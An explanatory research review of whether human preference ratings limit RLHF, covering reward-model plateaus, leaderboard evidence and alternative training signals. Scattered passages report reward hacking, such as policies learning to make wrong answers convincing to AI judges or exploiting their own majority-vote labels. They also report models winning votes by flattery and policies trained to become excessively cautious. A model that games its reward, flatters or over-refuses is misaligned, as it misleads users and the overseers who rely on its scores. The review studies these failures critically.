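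Wang and colleagues attribute the result in the third row mainly to style. Early in training, the reward model relied heavily on length. It predicted the voters' choice 82% of the time when they had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. With more training, the second figure rose while the first stayed about the same, so the reward model became less dependent on length. Many of the people and models behind the test data may still have favored long answers. The reward model could therefore have been learning to judge content better without agreeing with them more often.

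To test this, the researchers adjusted the results for length and formatting. The largest reward model then did better than the medium one on the two sets of human choices, which supports their explanation. But more training data still didn't improve the results, and the researchers don't explain why. The adjustment hardly changed the results on HelpSteer2, a test set of choices by trained annotators, so a conflict over style can't explain why the curve was flat there.

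Disagreement between raters could also flatten the curve. Wang and colleagues measured the Bradley–Terry loss, which can approach zero if every question has a clear answer. If raters split 65 to 35 on every pair, even a perfect reward model has a loss of 0.65, while guessing gives 0.69. That leaves little room for improvement, so the curve could be flat on such a test whether or not the reward model had stopped learning.

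The 72-billion-parameter model improved when the researchers trained it further on other preference datasets. After training on about 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, it predicted 66.7% of the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena. After training on a different dataset with about 800,000 pairs, it predicted 68.9%. A reward model can therefore probably learn more about these visitors' tastes than the plateau suggested. The plateau may have been the limit of what a model can learn about them from Stack Exchange votes.

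The level-off point also depended on how the results were judged. In another experiment, the 72-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 256 chatbot answers for each prompt in two tests, both judged by a language model. Results peaked after 0.6 million training pairs on Alpaca Eval but kept improving until 10 million on Arena Hard. The judge is instructed to value concise answers on Arena Hard but not on Alpaca Eval.

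### What the same money buys

Preferences from language models are much cheaper than preferences from people. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared the results of spending the same amount on each. They estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30. For a synthetic comparison, one model writes a conversation with two possible replies and another chooses between them, which costs one cent for a helpfulness task and two cents for a summary. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data, first to imitate the preferred answers and then with direct preference optimisation. A language model judged the trained models' answers against reference answers.

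Synthetic data produced most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars of spending, after which results levelled off or fell. Human data had little effect at these budgets, because $1,000 buys only 769 comparisons. At $13,000, the best human dataset overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models. On summaries, human data never caught up. For Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the win rate was 59% with $13,000 of human data and 72% at the peak for synthetic data.

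Banerjee and colleagues conclude that synthetic data saturates early, while more human data keeps improving results. This contrast is less clear than it looks because they tested much more synthetic data. At the study's prices, $100 buys about 9,800 synthetic helpfulness comparisons, almost as many as the 10,000 human comparisons that cost $13,000. The synthetic curve continues to about 98,000 comparisons, while the human curve stops at 10,000 and might also have levelled off with ten times as much data. There is some sign of this in one longer experiment, where Qwen 2.5 7B's win rate on summaries rose from 42% with 6,000 human comparisons to 52% with 10,000, but only to 53% with 12,000.

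The synthetic plateau is weak evidence about human raters, because it involved none. A single small model wrote all the answers, so extra examples may have added less and less that was new. On helpfulness, Olmo 3 7B's win rate fell from 88% to 79% at the highest synthetic budget, while the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The drop looks more like a fault in training than a limit on what the judge could recognise.

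A language model also made the final comparisons, and it might favour the kind of answer that other language models choose. Two of the researchers checked 50 of its decisions on each task and agreed with it 66–78% of the time. They agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60% of the summaries. The model therefore agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other, but the sample was small.

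The source of the human preferences mattered as well as the amount. In all three cases, models trained on Reddit votes did worse than they had before the training. Banerjee and colleagues point out that such votes also reward humour and visibility. Wang and colleagues had also found that 800,000 pairs from Reddit trained a worse reward model than the same number from Stack Exchange.

### Matching plateaus to causes

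To find a ceiling set by raters, researchers would have to keep collecting new ratings and training new reward models on them until raters no longer preferred answers that an independent check identified as better. None of these experiments did this. Bai and colleagues came closest, and in their controlled comparison the newer ratings still helped.

The table gives the best-supported cause of each plateau. The four possible causes are that raters can't see the difference, that they share a wrong preference, that pooling their ratings hides what some of them notice, and that the reward model fails before the raters do.

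| Plateau or decline | Best-supported cause | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gold scores peak and then fall (Gao and colleagues) | Reward model fails first | The gold model defines quality, so only the proxy can be wrong |
| Crowdworkers' approval rises less than reward scores (Bai and colleagues) | Reward model fails first | The same number of ratings on better answers produced a better policy |
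| Policies become excessively cautious (Bai and colleagues) | None of the four | The procedure asked raters for the more harmful reply |
| Mathematics and coding scores level off while reward rises (Hou and colleagues) | Reward model fails first, perhaps together with the training algorithm | The reward model learned from correctness labels |
| Larger policies gain less (Hou and colleagues) | Not established | Larger policies may have had fewer errors left to remove |
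| Five million new prompts add nothing (Shen and colleagues) | Reward model fails first | People could see that many high-scoring answers were worse |
| Predictions of people's taste stop improving (Wang and colleagues) | Not established, but differences between groups of raters probably contribute | Adjusting for style explains only part of the result |
| Synthetic comparisons stop helping (Banerjee and colleagues) | None of the four | One small model wrote every answer, and no person rated them |

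## Do people's ratings still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones?

Public leaderboards provide a rough version of the experiment missing from the training studies. People compare new models with older ones, and researchers test the same models independently. If raters could no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, the stronger models would stop winning these comparisons even as their test scores rose.

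### Predicting a single vote

Prolific, a company that recruits people for research studies, runs a leaderboard called HUMAINE. Each participant talks to two unnamed models about any subject, compares them on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and ethics, and chooses an overall winner. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) presented the method and used it on 28 models. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers a later run, up to June 2026, with 51 models, 23,707 people in the UK and the US, and 50,769 votes that picked a winner.

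Each model took part in about 2,000 of these votes on average, enough to estimate its win rate to within about two percentage points. HUMAINE can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but it often can't separate models that rank close together, so Prolific groups the models into tiers.

Prolific also tried to predict each vote from the conversation, using features such as length, structure, hedging and flattery, along with quality scores from a language model. These predictors were right about 66% of the time, and no design change improved this by more than about half a point. A language model that read both conversations and picked the winner was only about one point more accurate, even when given the rater's past reasoning. Prolific then had a model explain people's choices and turned the explanations into new features. When conversations were scored on these features without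 revealing the winner, predictions became 1.4 points less accurate, so the explanations were probably rationalisations.

Many of the errors came from close contests. When there was a clear winner, the measured gap in quality was more than twice as large and the winner was easy to predict. The 66% accuracy therefore depends partly on which models took part. It would fall if Prolific added more models of similar quality, even if people judged as well as before.

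Prolific has a commercial interest in this result, because it implies that software can't replace the people the company recruits. Sacra, in its investment-research note *Prolific Builds Human Evaluation Platform*, adds that HUMAINE gives Prolific influence over how developers test their models. These interests are a reason to want an independent replication, though the failed attempts to beat 66% are still informative.

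### What the 66% limits

Prolific also found that a single underlying judgement accounts for 65% of the variance in people's answers to the five questions, because someone who prefers a model tends to rate it higher on everything. Prolific treats this share as a natural ceiling on prediction and thinks its closeness to the 66% limit is probably not a coincidence.

The two percentages measure different things. A predictor that tosses a coin explains none of the variance but is right 50% of the time. If a predictor's score and a rater's preference both follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ, the predictor picks the right winner with probability

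1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

Explaining 65% of the variance (ρ² = 0.65) gives an accuracy of 80%, while an accuracy of 66% corresponds to explaining only 23% of the variance.

The 65% also describes how a person's five answers relate to one another, not how they relate to the conversation. If each person tossed a coin once and used the result to answer all five questions, a single factor would explain all of the variance, but no predictor could use the conversation to predict the answers better than chance.

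A limit on predicting single votes does not have to limit training. If people choose the better answer 66% of the time on every pair, even a perfect judge of quality could predict only 66% of their votes, but a reward model can still average out their independent mistakes. The limit would matter more if people were responding to something real that the text doesn't show, such as whether advice suited circumstances they never mentioned, because a reward model that reads only the text could not learn this.

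Prolific plans to ask the same people to make the same comparisons twice. If all the predictors' remaining errors come from inconsistent choices, people should repeat their earlier choice between 55% and 66% of the time. The rate would be 55% if every choice is equally uncertain, and 66% if some choices are certain and the rest are random. A rate well above 66% would suggest that the predictors missed stable preferences, unless people remembered what they chose the first time.

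### Substance and flattery

Prolific used a language model's scores for features of each conversation to find out what voters reward. The table converts the results into win rates, showing how often a model would win if it scored one standard deviation higher than its opponent on a feature and the contest were otherwise even. The last column adjusts for each model's overall strength.

| Feature | All votes pooled | Adjusted for model strength |
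|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 60% | 56% |
| Flattery | 57% | 53% |
| Length | 48% | 49% |

For flattery, these win rates correspond to multiplying the odds of winning by 1.33 in the pooled votes and by 1.12 after the adjustment. The pooled figure can be higher only if models that win more also tend to flatter more. Prolific instead attributes the difference to weak models that happen to flatter, but weak models lose more often, so their flattery would lower the pooled figure. Some of the models that win more may do so because they flatter. If so, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate, and 1.12 is too low.

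Prolific warns that a reward model trained on pooled votes would learn to reward flattery more than twice as much as people actually value it. This risk applies to datasets that mix answers from many models. A developer who compares two answers from the same version of a model avoids it, but still trains on any real preference people have for flattery.

People chose a more effective answer without extra length or flattery about 2.5 times as often as they chose a less effective answer with them. This advantage seems to be shrinking. Between mid-2025 and 2026, the gap between these two kinds of win narrowed from about 10 percentage points to 6, while the share of votes decided on surface features rose from 6.6% towards 9%. If all these figures use the same categories, the ratio is now closer to 1.7 to 1, and about three-quarters of votes fit neither category.

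Newer models don't flatter more than older ones, according to Prolific, which attributes the change to models becoming closer in quality. The adjusted odds show how this could happen. Flattery one standard deviation above a rival's can outweigh a disadvantage in substance of up to

log(1.12) / log(1.28) = 0.46

standard deviations, where 1.28 is the adjusted odds ratio for achieving the user's goal. As models converge, more contests fall within this range, and raters whose tastes have not changed choose the worse answer more often. The threshold is only approximate, because errors in the language model's scores may make substance look less important than it is.

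When models are close, their rankings also depend on who votes. Age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the variation in people's judgments. Yet US participants rank the leading DeepSeek and Qwen models three or four places higher than UK participants do, because a slight preference across thousands of votes is enough to move a model past several others with nearly the same score.

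### Careful answers that lose

In HUMAINE, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, receive top marks for helpfulness and completeness but finish in the bottom half of the ranking. Prolific describes their answers as careful and clinical, and concludes that a model can be more correct but less preferred. However, Prolific doesn't report checking the answers against known facts. The top-ranked model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reasons before answering, so reasoning alone can't explain the low ranks.

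Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, another leaderboard based on votes, has a similar pattern. The chat version of GPT-5 shares eighth place, while GPT-5 with medium reasoning is 24th, next to the much weaker Llama 4 Maverick. Five Claude models appear both with and without extended thinking, and four of them rank lower with it.

Visitors to Arena, formerly LMArena, lean slightly the other way. Arena (2026) gives the high-effort versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 seven more points than the ordinary versions, equivalent to a 51% win rate. Voters therefore don't dislike reasoning in general. The low ranks may reflect how particular developers trained their reasoning models to write, or how long people had to wait.

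### The crowded top of Arena

People's votes still distinguish models of very different strength. On 22 November 2026, Arena ranked 427 models on its text leaderboard using 9.2 million votes. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,527 points, while Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model, had 1,305. That gap implies that the leader would win 78% of comparisons between the two. Over a year or more, voters have also clearly come to prefer newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led for much of 2025, had fallen to 95th.

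Progress among the top models is harder to see. The table compares each leader with Claude Opus 4.6, which ranked first in March 2026 according to Codesota's *The Arena Ledger* (2026). The September figures come from Arena, and the October figures come from IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by a Chinese technology site.

| 2026 | Leader | Leader's score | Claude Opus 4.6 | Implied win rate |
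|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,502 | 1,502 | – |
| September | Claude Fable 5 | 1,506 | 1,505 | 50% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,525 | 1,504 | 53% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | 1,503 | 53% |

After eight months, the best model would beat the March leader only about 53% of the time. By the earlier formula, detecting a preference this small takes around 1,600 direct comparisons, which Arena's traffic can easily supply.

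Comparing top scores from different dates can be misleading because Arena recalculates old scores as new votes arrive and sometimes changes its method. Google announced a score of 1,501 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, but a year later the model ranked 24th, among models with about 1,486 points. The top score appears to have risen 26 points over the year, but the gain is nearer 41 points on the current scale, which corresponds to a 56% win rate for the current top model against Gemini 3 Pro.

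The gaps between the leading models are small but have not clearly narrowed in recent weeks. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) shows that the top ten spanned 31 points in mid-October and 26 on 22 November, with margins of error of up to ten points on individual scores. The gap between first and tenth place also shrinks simply because there are more good models on the leaderboard.

People see larger differences when they can try out the result. On Arena's WebDev leaderboard, where models build websites, the top ten spanned 81 points in the same week. In the week to 15 November, Claude Fable 5.2 was 96 points ahead of Fable 5.1 on WebDev, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), which implies a 63% win rate. On the text leaderboard a week later, the two were level. Part of the WebDev gap may reflect slightly different effort settings, but voters could still recognise an improvement in websites that did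 not show up in their votes on everyday chat.

Easy prompts can hide a large difference in the same way. In November 2025, Arena introduced a category for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total and separate models more sharply, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Suppose a new model wins 80% of comparisons on these prompts and 50% on all the others. Its overall win rate is

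0.055 × 0.8 + 0.945 × 0.5 = 51.7%

The raters in this example can recognise better answers, but most users ask questions that both models already answer equally well. A 241-point lead on expert prompts therefore shrinks to about 11 points on the full leaderboard.

### Correcting for style

Some of a model's Arena score may come from the appearance of its answers. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the leaderboard, introduced an adjustment for the length of an answer and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and list items. The adjustment adds these features to the Bradley–Terry formula:

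log-odds that A beats B = r(A) − r(B) + γ · (A's style − B's style)

The fit estimates the models' scores, r, and the effect of style, γ, together. Suppose model A wins 60% of comparisons, a log-odds of 0.41, and its longer answers account for 0.25 of that. The adjusted gap is 0.16, so A would win only 54% if the answers were equally long. When LMSYS applied the adjustment to difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place and Llama 3.1 405B to third.

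The adjustment removes only the effects of style features Arena measures, such as length and number of headings, so it can miss flattery and overconfidence. The adjustment can also remove too much, since an answer may be longer because it contains something useful. Arena left its new search leaderboard unadjusted in August 2025 because style seemed to affect search answers differently.

Arena handles other biases similarly. In March 2026 it began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between models partway through. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added a term to its scoring formula for each bias, so the final scores depend on both the votes and Arena's judgement about which influences are irrelevant.

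### Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it promoted a high Arena score earned by an experimental version, not the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of its contests, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and changed its rules. The downloadable version ranked 260th in November 2026.

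The episode suggests that a developer can gain votes by training specifically for them, and that the resulting score may reveal little about the model people actually get. But it is weak evidence about a ceiling, because voters preferred the experimental version's answers, and their votes alone can't show whether those answers were more useful or only more pleasing.

Critics later objected that some companies privately tested several versions on the site and published only the best score. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed a number of their figures. But publishing only the best score can inflate it even if every vote is honest. If a company tests ten equally good versions, each with a margin of error of ten points, the highest score will on average be about eight points too high, which is nearly a third of the gap between first and tenth place. Since September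 2025, Arena has marked the score of any model it first tested anonymously as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release.

### Professionals as judges

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, uses experienced professionals as raters instead of the public. They compare a model's work with a human expert's in their own field, without knowing which is which. The tasks come from 44 occupations and include drafting a legal brief or a nursing plan. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the human expert in just under half of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

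These judges could still distinguish successive models over a period when Arena's top scores changed little. They had specialist knowledge and more substantial work to examine. However, OpenAI designed the test and reported the results for its own models. The headline figures also count ties as successes. A model that wins 40% of comparisons, ties 30% and loses 30% scores 70%, but would score 55% if each tie counted as half a win.

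A measure like this becomes less informative once models win most comparisons. Leaving ties aside, if one model beat the human experts 98% of the time and a better one 99%, it would take about 2,300 comparisons for each model to tell them apart. The Bradley–Terry formula implies that the better model would beat the other directly 67% of the time, and about 70 comparisons would be enough to detect that. Judges may therefore still see a difference between models when comparisons with human experts no longer show it, so comparing models with each other would keep the test useful for longer.

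Judges' mistakes lower the maximum score. If they pick the wrong piece of work 5% of the time, even a model that is always better than the human expert scores 95%. Direct comparisons between models avoid this limit, but they would also stop distinguishing models if the professionals could no longer tell which work was better.

### Votes beside capability tests

OpenAI's models clearly do better on tests than in people's votes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. Once frontier models understand how a puzzle works, they generally solve it about as efficiently as people do, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Arena added Astra to its text leaderboard in September 2026, but no OpenAI model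 was in the top 15 in late November.

Broader measures match the votes more closely. Willison (2026) reported that at Astra's launch, the testing company Artificial Analysis placed it five points below Claude Fable 5.1 on its index of general ability, and also below Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Fable 5.1 and Muse Spark 1.3 were both in Arena's top 15. A revised index a few days later put Astra and Fable 5.1 level, so test rankings also depend on which tasks the tests include. Astra also did well where voters could see its code working, and was second on WebDev in mid-October.

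Arena rankings and test results differ more sharply for an older pair of models. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort is 113th on Arena's text leaderboard, below ChatGPT-4o Latest at 101st, even though ChatGPT-4o Latest is much weaker at mathematics and programming. The ranked version of ChatGPT-4o Latest dates from March 2025, a month before the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew. Voters apparently value something in its conversation that mathematics and programming tests don't measure, which may be warmth or clarity as easily as flattery.

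Such a disagreement would be evidence of a limit in the raters only if they had a fair chance to see the stronger model's advantage and still didn't prefer that model. Most Arena prompts don't involve research mathematics, so a model can get much better at research mathematics without giving voters a reason to choose it more often. A developer may also have trained one model for coding and another for conversation.

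A low rank is evidence that a model has not reached the ceiling, where voters can no longer recognise improvements. If people prefer another model's answers to GPT-5's, more training on their ratings could still move GPT-5 towards those answers. Only the top models could have reached the ceiling, and Gemini 4's lead over the earlier leaders shows that those earlier leaders had not.

Researchers could test the raters more directly by showing them pairs of model answers to questions with checkable answers. In each pair, one answer would be right and the other wrong, and the two would be matched for length and tone. The test would be repeated with each new generation of models. If people chose the correct answer less often as the questions and models became more advanced, then regardless of the leaderboard results, their ratings would be becoming less reliable for distinguishing better models.

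## Which other training signals get past the limits of ratings?

Raters who miss an error may catch it if something points it out, and some tasks don't need raters at all. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) sort training signals by how much people must keep contributing during training. At level 0, people provide a judgement or a correct answer for every task. At level 1, they set a standard that a model applies to many answers. At level 2, the signal comes mainly from the model's own answers or from what happens when it acts. At levels 3 and 4, the model also generates its own tasks, and eventually the tasks, rewards and model all change together.

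| Signal | What people supply during training | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings with AI help | A choice between every pair of answers | 0 |
| Verifiable rewards | A correct answer or a test for every task | 0 |
| Rubrics and AI judges | Criteria or examples that a model can reuse | 1 |
| Agreement among the model's own answers | Tasks only | 2 |
| Measured consequences | Tasks, and somewhere to try out the answers | 2 |

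A higher level means less human work, but the signal may be less reliable.

### Giving raters a critic

In June 2024, OpenAI described CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that it had trained to point out mistakes in code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and CriticGPT learned to describe them. It caught more bugs than paid reviewers did, but it also reported some that didn't exist. Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

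This kind of help addresses the first cause of a ceiling, in which raters can't see which answer is better. Suppose one answer in each pair contains an error that raters notice 10% of the time. Those who notice it choose the other answer, while 60% of the rest choose the flawed one because it reads better. Raters then choose correctly in

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 46%

of cases, so more ratings would only strengthen the wrong preference. If a critic reveals the error in half of the cases that raters would have missed, they choose correctly 73% of the time. But if the critic also invents a serious flaw in the correct answer in 20% of pairs, and raters always believe it, the figure falls to 58%. At 40%, it falls to 44%, and raters would do better without the critic.

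A critic can also reduce the harm from pooling ratings, because it shows every rater problems that only a few would have noticed. It helps less when raters share a taste for flattery.

Newer tests mostly leave out human raters. Yang and colleagues describe JETTS, a benchmark that measures whether a judge model's critiques help another model improve its answers. They also describe a 2026 experiment by Zhou, in which a policy trained against an AI judge learned to make wrong answers more convincing without becoming more accurate. The judge had no reference answer, and the same wrong answers fooled judges from other model families. People assisted by a critic might have been harder to fool, but the experiment is a reason to test critics on answers from a policy trained against those critics.

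### Checking against a known answer

Verifiable rewards replace the rater with an automatic check. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave the first open account of a leading reasoning model trained in this way when it released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one or runs the model's code against tests. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, then calculates for each answer

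advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all eight are wrong, their scores all equal the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

Because nobody compares answers, raters can't miss an error, share a wrong preference or outvote a better-informed minority. The policy also has no learned reward model to exploit, although it may still find gaps in the check. *CAPE* (Ball, 2025), which advocates training models on written requirements, gives DeepSeek-R1's score on AIME, a demanding American school mathematics competition, as 79.8%. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites the released model as an example of how developers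 combine automatic checks with human preferences, so it isn't a pure test of verifiable rewards.

Verifiable rewards still depend on human judgement when people write the problems, answers and tests. Yang and colleagues keep these rewards at level 0 because people have to write a new answer or test for every new problem, which is expensive in expert fields. Many questions also lack an answer that a simple program can check. Ball cites an analysis by Su and colleagues in which 60.3% of mathematical problems had a single numerical answer, as did 45.4% of more complex questions from several fields.

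Automatic checks also make mistakes. Rejecting good answers, for example because of an unfamiliar format, tends to delay learning. Accepting bad answers is usually worse, because the model can learn to produce more of them. Yang and colleagues cite work in which accepting bad answers led to plateaus or collapse, so a model can plateau even when no humans rate its answers.

A correct final answer may also come from bad reasoning, and a check of only the final answer rewards it as much as one reached by sound reasoning. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) examined the reasoning only in answers that had passed the check. The reasoning was worse on problems that the model had rarely solved at the start, and it improved little during training on the problems that the model failed to learn.

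### New abilities or more reliable ones?

An automatic check can reinforce a solution only after the model has produced it. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and writes 16 answers, the chance that at least one is right is 0.16%, so even if the check is accurate, there is almost never a correct answer for it to reinforce.

Researchers disagree about whether verifiable rewards add abilities or only make existing ones more reliable. They often measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time before training, and afterwards always solves the first and never the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 50%, but its average pass@100 falls from 99% to 50%.

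*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence. Several groups, including Yue and colleagues in 2025, found that the trained model's pass@k often fell below the original model's, which suggests that training had narrowed what the model tried. Other groups found substantial improvements. The paper agrees with the second group and argues that a model can combine small steps it already performs into longer solutions it could not produce before.

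Part of the dispute may be about what counts as new. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 30-step solution in 0.12% of attempts. If training raises the rate for each step to 95%, it completes 21% of them. Training has only made each step more reliable, but the model now solves problems it almost never solved before.

### Points for meeting an expert's criteria

A rubric lists criteria and assigns points to each. For a question about a new medicine, a doctor writing the rubric might assign five points for the right dose, three for a warning about interactions and one for plain language. A judge model awards the points, and training uses the total. The points are cardinal scores, so they show how much each criterion matters.

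Rubrics give the judge specific criteria to check, and an expert's criterion can count without majority support. They can therefore reduce the first and third causes of a ceiling. They reduce the effect of a shared liking for confident prose only if the judge keeps to the criteria, and a policy can still exploit the judge's mistakes. Yang and colleagues cite cases in which AI judges rewarded answers containing only punctuation, and others in which policies learned to exploit biases in the rubrics.

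Experts apply their judgement by choosing the criteria and the points for each, so an answer earns no points for anything they leave out. Some methods generate rubrics automatically, but they still need a source for their standards. OpenRubrics, for example, derives criteria by contrasting preferred answers with rejected ones, so a mistake in the preferences can become a criterion.

The most impressive results come from mathematical proofs, where checking the final answer isn't enough. DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained using a verifier model that had to identify specific problems in a proof, with a second check to catch any that weren't real. Ball reports that it solved five of six problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. But experts largely agree on what makes a proof valid, so these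 scores are weak evidence that rubrics would work as well for essays or advice.

### Does CAPE demonstrate a preference ceiling?

Ball, of Superficial Labs, wants developers to turn requirements into rules that a computer can check. For example, a hospital might require a model to recommend only medicines on its approved list. A program or a trained verifier finds violations in the model's answers, and developers then train the model on corrected versions.

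The paper contrasts this with a "preference ceiling", at which RLHF and direct preference optimisation "plateau at human disagreement". Its argument is that annotators disagree on 30–50% of subtle comparisons, so additional computing power amplifies noise. But disagreement alone doesn't create a ceiling. If each rater independently picks the majority's choice with probability p, two raters disagree in

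2p(1 − p)

of cases. If they disagree 30% of the time, 82% of raters favour the majority's choice. At 40% the figure is 72%, and even at 49% it is 57%. The preference disappears only when disagreement reaches 50%.

In the overoptimisation experiments by Gao and colleagues, which Ball also cites, a gold reward model measured true quality, not human evaluation as he says. That model also supplied the training labels, without any disagreement, so disagreement can't have caused the decline in quality. Ball reports that RLHF and direct preference optimisation plateaued at similar levels in his own experiments, but a shared plateau could have any of several causes. CAPE therefore asserts a ceiling set by disagreement without establishing one.

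The paper's evidence for written rules is also weaker than it looks. Five annotators judged 500 model outputs in three ways.

| What the annotators did | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Answered "Is this good medical advice?" | 63% |
| Checked whether it recommended only listed medicines and flagged conditions that ruled them out | 85% |
| Ran a program that checks the rule and reported the result | 99% |

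In the last condition, annotators agreed almost completely because they were all reading the output of the same program, so their agreement doesn't show that following the rule produces good medical advice.

Ball reports 81% fewer violations than with direct preference optimisation, across 109,500 examples in six fields. This result supports using explicit rules when developers know exactly what they want. He accepts that beauty, humour and novelty still require preferences.

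### When a model supplies the judgements

In training from AI feedback, a language model chooses between answers in place of a person. It costs much less than a person and can read every page of a long proof, so it may catch errors that hurried raters miss. But it has learned from human writing and often from human ratings, so it can favour long, confident answers, as people do. AI judges also have biases of their own, such as favouring answers they wrote or answers in a particular position.

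A self-rewarding model writes several answers, scores them itself, and trains on pairs made from its highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Meta-rewarding has the model also judge its own judgements. Yang and colleagues place both methods between levels 1 and 2, because many such models still start from human examples or use instructions that people wrote for the judge.

Other methods reward agreement. The model answers a question many times, treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards every attempt that gave it. Suppose the right answer is the most common one on 70% of questions. On these the model gives it half the time, and on the rest it gives it 20% of the time. Its accuracy is

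0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 41%

If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 70% and then stops, because every attempt at a question gives the same answer and there is nothing left to reinforce. On the other 30% of questions, the model no longer gives the right answer. Learning on one question might help with others, but voting can't correct a mistake that most attempts share.

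According to Yang and colleagues, Shafayat and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on the majority vote among its own answers helped at first, but accuracy could later collapse as the model learned to exploit those labels. Rewarding a model for confidence also tends to improve accuracy early and reduce it later. Changing the training settings can postpone the decline, but the signal still provides no independent evidence of which answers are right.

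SPELL is another system in which one model both answers questions and judges the answers. Its judge could eventually mark every answer correct if it were trained only on its own majority votes. The researchers limited this risk by also testing the judge on questions with known answers. This brings back some human input, but far less than rating every answer would.

AI feedback can plateau even when its judgements are sound, if its examples no longer contain anything new. This may have happened with Banerjee and colleagues' synthetic comparisons.

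### Letting results decide

A developer can also run the model's program, let the model play a game, or have it operate a simulated computer, and then reward it based on the result. Silver and Sutton favour this kind of signal because the result can reveal a good strategy that experts would have undervalued. When a rule determines the outcome, this signal avoids all four causes of the ceiling, since no rater or reward model has to identify the better answer.

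In SPIRAL, a model plays language games against copies of itself and learns from wins and losses. Yang and colleagues think this kind of signal most clearly separates the model being trained from the evidence used to score it. The model's opponent improves along with it, and some of the gains carried over to tasks outside the games.

Acting in an environment doesn't guarantee such a reward. Many models that learn to search the web are still trained by comparing their final answer with a known one. Sometimes the outcome itself requires judgement. ZeroGUI trains models to operate computer programs and uses a vision model to judge whether the screenshots show success. It ignores the trained model's own claim to have finished and requires several judgements to be unanimous.

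Formal mathematics provides an unusually strict check, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in the language Lean. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's Claude produced a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers. Anthropic has since shortened the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to thezvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #196*. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, more cautiously calls it a "claimed proof".

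No rater could compare two proofs of that length, but a computer can check either one. People still need to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture. We also can't tell from the achievement which training signals made Claude capable of it.

Outside mathematics, people decide which outcomes to reward. If a simulated patient recovers whenever a model prescribes antibiotics, the model will learn to prescribe them even when they wouldn't help a real patient, and real patients will suffer. More training in the same simulator would not reveal the problem.

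### From mathematics to conversation

If training on checkable tasks also improved writing and advice, developers could avoid the limits of ratings even where no automatic check exists. Yin and colleagues tested this with a four-billion-parameter model that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. They trained each copy of it on 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. One source was a reward model, which was trained on preferences between answers and was never given the correct ones.

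| Prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Some of the benefit of training on mathematics with an automatic check carried over to chat. This training produced 45% of the improvement on AlpacaEval that chat training did, and 71% on Arena-Hard. A model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions, from a wider range of subjects, did no better on chat. Adding chat prompts did help, and a model trained on a mixture of checked mathematics and chat prompts scored by the reward model reached 81.0 on MATH500 and 76.3 on Arena-Hard.

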